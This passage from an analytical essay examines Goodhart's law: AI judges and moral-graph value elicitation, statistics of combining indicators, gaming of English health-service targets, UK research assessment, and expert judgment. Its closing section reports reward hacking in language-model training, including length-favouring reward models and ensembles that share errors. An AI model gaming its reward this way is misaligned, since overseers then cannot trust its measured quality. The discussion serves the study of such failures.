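1. *Eliciting values.* A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond. If someone answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves and what they paid attention to. It writes the result on a "values card". A person who starts with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping someone decide without pushing an agenda.
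2. *Comparing values.* A language model writes short stories about someone who moves from one value to another. Other participants say whether the person became wiser. If most agree, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labeled with the situation it applies to.
3. *Combining values.* PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, scores the values. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from A's support.

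In a trial with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics, the process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97 percent finished with a values card, 89 percent said the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value ended up in a fair place. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they began.

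Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether experience would count. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it concerns a single value that came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 percent).

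A moral graph can leave two values unranked or show that each applies in a different situation, which suits incommensurable goods. But PageRank then gives every value a number, so a developer who trains on those numbers puts all the values on one scale.

The AI that ran the trial also partly shaped its results. A model wrote the cards and the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants were about as likely to endorse values from other questions as values from their own (38.3 against 38.2 percent). The researchers think this suggests that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were too agreeable to reject. High satisfaction shows that people accepted the process, but the trial did not test whether a model trained on the graph would behave better.

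In 2025 Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others extended this approach to propose *thick models of value*. They argue that a list of preferences or a single utility score can't distinguish a lasting value from a passing urge or an addiction. A thick model would record more about a choice, including the reasons for it and the social norms around it. Someone who opens an app forty times a day has revealed a preference, but a thick model could also record that she wants to be present with her children and sees her use of the app as a failure to do so. This is a proposal for what to measure, and researchers would still have to show that an AI model can fill in the record accurately.

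### Telling measurement from false confidence

Chen and colleagues predict that rubrics will be "the enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". The opposing worry is that when AI checks AI, the two may agree because they share the same blind spots, and people may take that agreement for evidence of quality. High scores from AI judges fit both views, so they can't decide between them. Three other kinds of evidence could:

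- *Expert grades during training.* If AI judges really measure quality, experts who don't know which answers came later should also rate the later ones higher. If the confidence is false, the judges' scores will rise while the experts' stay flat or fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts doesn't settle this, because it used answers from models that had not trained against those judges.
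- *Planted errors.* Researchers can insert known mistakes into good answers and count how many each judge misses. If two judges each miss 20 percent independently, both will miss the same mistake only 4 percent of the time. If both miss 15 percent, the second judge adds little.
- *Later results.* A hospital can check whether patients recover, and a school can give its pupils a test without AI.

Experts need to grade only a random sample of 400 answers to estimate the share they would accept to within about 5 percentage points, even if the AI judge has scored millions. This makes it practical to keep checking AI judgments of medical advice or a pupil's proof. On the abortion question, no panel of experts could give a verdict that everyone would accept as the standard, so an AI judge can be checked only against what people say they value.

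## Combining many indicators with expert judgment

A school that doesn't fully trust its exam, its inspectors or an AI judge can use all three. If these measures fail in different ways, combining them might slow the growth of the gap between measured and unmeasured goods predicted in premise 4. People could use their own judgment where every measure falls short.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

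Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal, and adding measures helps with some much more than others:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from a school | Do more measures help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scorers also selects for lucky errors | The top school of 100 was partly lucky | Yes, unless the errors are shared |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the usual relationship breaks down | Homework helps until pupils are exhausted | Only if the measures break down at different points |
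| Causal | Someone raises the score without raising the goal | Lessons in exam technique | Only if the same action doesn't raise them all |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the measure | Staff alter answers | Somewhat, because they have more to fake |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest to overcome, because statisticians can allow for luck. If quality and error vary equally across schools and both follow bell curves, a school that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average. Extremal failure is harder to foresee because the change is sudden. Manheim and Garrabrant cite instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design speed. Ten instruments of the same model would all read too low in the same storm.

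Exam technique can make the results of two exams misleading, since it raises marks on both. An examiner who asks pupils to explain their reasoning would be harder to fool this way.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of n indicators equals the true quality plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

We can think of each error as having a shared part with variance ρ and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The separate parts tend to cancel out, but the shared part is the same in every indicator. With ρ = 0.3, the result is:

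| Number of indicators | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.307 |
| Unlimited | 0.3 |

Ten indicators achieve 90 percent of the possible reduction. Even an unlimited number would do no better than three or four indicators with unrelated errors.

Indicators often share errors because many come from the same records. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes research on which facts in patients' medical records predict a stroke. The predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which are implausible causes of stroke. The records showed only the strokes that doctors had diagnosed, so the predictors largely identified people who used a lot of health care. Adding more predictors from the same records would not have corrected this error.

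Variance can also hide rare but enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of optimizing a measure very hard depends on how often its error is extreme. Further optimization is useless for the true goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful in the strong form, and frequent extreme errors make harm more likely. Averaging several indicators offers limited protection, since an error of 50 in one of ten still moves the average by 5. The median would hardly move, but it would also hardly move if only one indicator correctly detected a disaster.

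Averaging indicators does not help measure a good that none of them measures. If a school's value is G + U and every indicator measures only G, averaging a thousand of them will give an excellent estimate of G and no information about U. This could even make matters worse, because once luck is mostly averaged out, the school may feel safe paying large bonuses for G, which would draw teachers away from U.

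### How to make measures harder to game

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends several ways to make gaming harder, each with a cost:

| Method | Why it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse measures | One trick no longer raises the whole score | People may not know what to focus on |
| Secret measures | People can't aim at what they don't know about | Secrets leak, and people may distrust the system |
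| Random weights | Gaming a particular measure may earn nothing | Rewards match the goal less closely and may seem unfair |
| Measures chosen afterwards | Evaluators can drop a measure that people have gamed | Evaluators gain power that they may abuse |

If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, art adds nothing to it. Manheim suggests that even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, would reduce the pressure to cancel them. But the measure needs enough weight. Neth showed that an optimizer can still drive a good to its minimum when a proxy gives it too little weight. Adding tests in more subjects also won't help if pupils cheat on all of them.

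Random weights can save money, because only the measure that is drawn has to be collected. Suppose a ministry has four possible measures and pays a school £10,000 for a good result. If it averages all four, a trick that works on only one earns £2,500. If it draws one measure at random after the year ends, the trick still earns £2,500 on average, and a real improvement that shows up on all four still earns £10,000. The average incentives are the same, but the school bears more risk, because the trick now earns either £10,000 or nothing.

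Secrecy works best when evaluators use a measure once and replace it, as examiners do with exam questions. To limit abuse when measures are chosen afterwards, Manheim proposes fixing a list in advance and letting an independent party decide only which measures to drop or how to weight them. He also suggests that, before adopting a measure, evaluators ask people to imagine how they would game it. For example, a teacher planning to give marks for asking questions would soon realize that pupils will ask pointless ones.

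Sometimes it is enough to optimize less hard, by rewarding people for reaching a standard, not for every point above it. But even a standard can backfire. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours, which airlines began to treat as targets. He also thinks an organization should sometimes stop basing rewards on a measure, or stop measuring altogether.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend collecting accounts from the people affected, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, and using several measures without combining them into one score. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours as the basis for bonuses with seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. But a bonus is a single sum, so someone at the firm still has to weigh the criteria against each other. Governments that use welfare dashboards likewise have to weigh the indicators.

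### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001, the English health service published yearly star ratings of its hospital and ambulance organizations, known as trusts. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, with a few "key targets" treated separately. Managers of badly rated trusts risked public shame and dismissal. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets.

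Reported results improved. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10, 16 and 22 percent. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found a similar contrast for ambulances. All the countries compared aimed to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England met this target.

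Some of the reported improvement was not real. Investigators found that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, an account of health policy, describes hospitals that met their targets by treating the people who had waited longest before others with more urgent needs.

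Patients whom the targets did not cover suffered the worst harm. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Patient surveys, which hospitals did not control, give a better idea of how much of the progress was real. In official figures, the share of patients who spent less than four hours in emergency departments rose from about 77 percent in 2002 to 96 percent in 2004/05. In the surveys, it rose only from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and the periods don't match exactly, but the two sources together suggest a real improvement less than half as large as the official one.

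Nicholas Timmins, a health policy writer quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked, because waiting times fell sharply. He is probably right about waiting times. But Bevan and Hood object that nobody knows what harm this did elsewhere, because there was no systematic audit. They cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. Fifty kinds of target therefore failed to protect aspects of care that none of them measured. The patient surveys and incident forms were more useful because they came from people with less reason to make the results look good.

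The four-hour target continued to cause problems long after the star ratings. Edwards and Black (2023) describe emergency departments that move patients to potentially unsuitable places just before the four hours are up.

### Research assessment in the United Kingdom

British universities receive about £2 billion a year partly on the basis of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of academics grade research. Reading so much work is expensive, so people have often proposed using citation counts instead. *The Metric Tide*, an independent review published in 2015, compared a range of indicators with the grades panels had given individual publications in the 2014 exercise. The match was too weak for the indicators to replace the panels, so the review recommended using indicators to support expert judgment.

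Weak agreement does not show which side was wrong. If panel grades and citations each have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other will be only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even though they are equally good. Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman later found much stronger agreement in some fields, including physics, when they compared whole institutions instead of single papers, as we would expect if many of the errors cancel out across an institution's papers. Citations might be good enough to divide money between large physics departments, but not to decide whether one physicist deserves a job.

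The next exercise, REF 2029, still relies on panels. According to Universities UK, the organizers had appointed 890 panel members, and results are due in December 2029. After a pause in autumn 2025, REF 2029 announced these weights:

- 55 percent for contributions to knowledge and understanding, which BISA, an association for international studies, says panels will judge only on the publications and other outputs that universities submit
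- 25 percent for the effects of research outside universities
- 20 percent for strategy, people and the research environment

The weight for outputs was previously 50 percent (REF 2029, 2025). The funding bodies raised it after considering a pilot of ways to assess research culture. Times Higher Education's *Fears over 'polishing' of REF statements spark audit calls* reports that the pilot found only a few measures that panels could use to judge universities fairly without much extra work. Universities will therefore describe their research environment largely in written statements.

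Written statements can include things that no indicator captures, but they also reward good writing. If a polished statement raises a university's environment grade by one point, the university's overall result rises by 0.2 points, the same gain as raising the average grade of its outputs by 0.36 points. One professor told Times Higher Education that universities may use AI to polish their statements until panels cannot tell them apart. Simon Green, who served on the pilot, said panels would find misrepresentation hard to prove. The organizers promised audits, and final guidance was due in autumn 2026.

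### How reliable is expert judgment?

Employers also use judgment because some good work is easy to see but hard to count. A manager may know that someone helps colleagues, but a contract can't define "helpful" precisely enough for a court to enforce. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that a bonus based on such judgment depends on trust. In a simple version of their model, the firm will keep its promise only if

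bonus ≤ yearly value of its workers' trust ÷ interest rate.

If trust adds £1,500 a year to profits and the interest rate is 10 percent, the firm will keep a promise to pay a bonus of up to £15,000. Suppose a new objective measure lets the firm do almost as well without trust, so that trust adds only £800 a year. The firm would now gain by breaking a promise of £10,000, and workers who realize this will stop believing the promise. A better measure can therefore end the use of judgment that protected unmeasured work, which supports premise 4.

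Managers can also have favourites. On a British fruit farm, Oriana Bandiera and other economists found that managers on fixed pay helped workers they had social ties with. Once their pay depended on the harvest, the managers gave more help to the most able workers, regardless of social ties. In this case, an objective measure improved the managers' judgment.

Even unbiased experts can make less accurate predictions than simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes such as students' grades and whether prisoners would reoffend after parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study, and later reviews of many more studies found a similar pattern. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found that even formulas that gave every factor equal weight often beat experts. Unlike a formula, an expert may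 judge two identical cases differently.

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, but he has just broken his leg, someone who knows this can make a better prediction. Experts may also help guard against extremal failures, which occur when a case no longer resembles the cases used to build the formula.

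All these comparisons needed a recorded outcome, so they covered only goods that someone could measure. They don't show that a formula would judge friendship or wisdom better than an expert, or that experts can judge such things. Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* notes that the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman agree that intuition works well in some fields. Klein had studied firefighters, who often make excellent decisions without measuring anything. The two argued that reliable intuition requires a regular environment and feedback from which to learn. Firefighters soon see whether a decision was right, but a careers adviser may never find out. Experts therefore have the least chance to improve their judgment of things that are hard to measure.

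The AI conference NeurIPS tested how consistent experts are in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending a sample of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree about 24, they accept only 12 of the same papers, so each rejects half of what the other accepts. Picking papers at random would produce about 36 disagreements, so the committees did better than chance, but the result for many papers depended on which committee read them.

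More reviewers would reduce this inconsistency but would not remove a preference shared by the whole field, such as a liking for fashionable topics. Similarly, V-Dem's model cannot correct for a change in standards that all its experts share.

### Several evaluators for AI systems

AI developers already combine rewards. DeepSeek, for example, used verifiers and added reward models for general requests only late in the final stage of training, because longer training against reward models led to reward hacking. This resembles Manheim's advice to limit how hard anyone maximizes a measure.

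Using several reward models helps less if they learned from the same examples. Gao and colleagues explain that longer answers may tend to be better because having more information makes an answer both longer and better. A reward model that learns to favor length will then push a language model toward longer answers that are no better. Other reward models trained on the same answers may also learn to favor length. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. The AI judges that Mahmoud and colleagues combined had the same weakness.

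The formula for averaging shows how much independent judgment can add. Suppose AI judges' errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Adding more and more of them can reduce the variance only to 0.8. If a human expert is no more accurate than a single AI judge but makes unrelated errors, a simple average of the expert's grade and that of the whole AI panel has an error variance of

(0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.45.

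One expert would therefore improve the result more than a million extra AI judges could. The advantage shrinks if the expert and the AI judges make the same errors, for example because the judges learned from experts' writing.

This bears on premise 4 because AI makes it very easy to add indicators, but most of them have similar errors. Independent evidence still requires people to interview patients, read research or follow pupils into adulthood, and better computers don't give people more time for this work. Evaluators can use that time more efficiently by checking random samples, as long as somebody has thought to ask about the good that is being lost. At the English eye hospital, the existing targets gave nobody a reason to ask about follow-up appointments.
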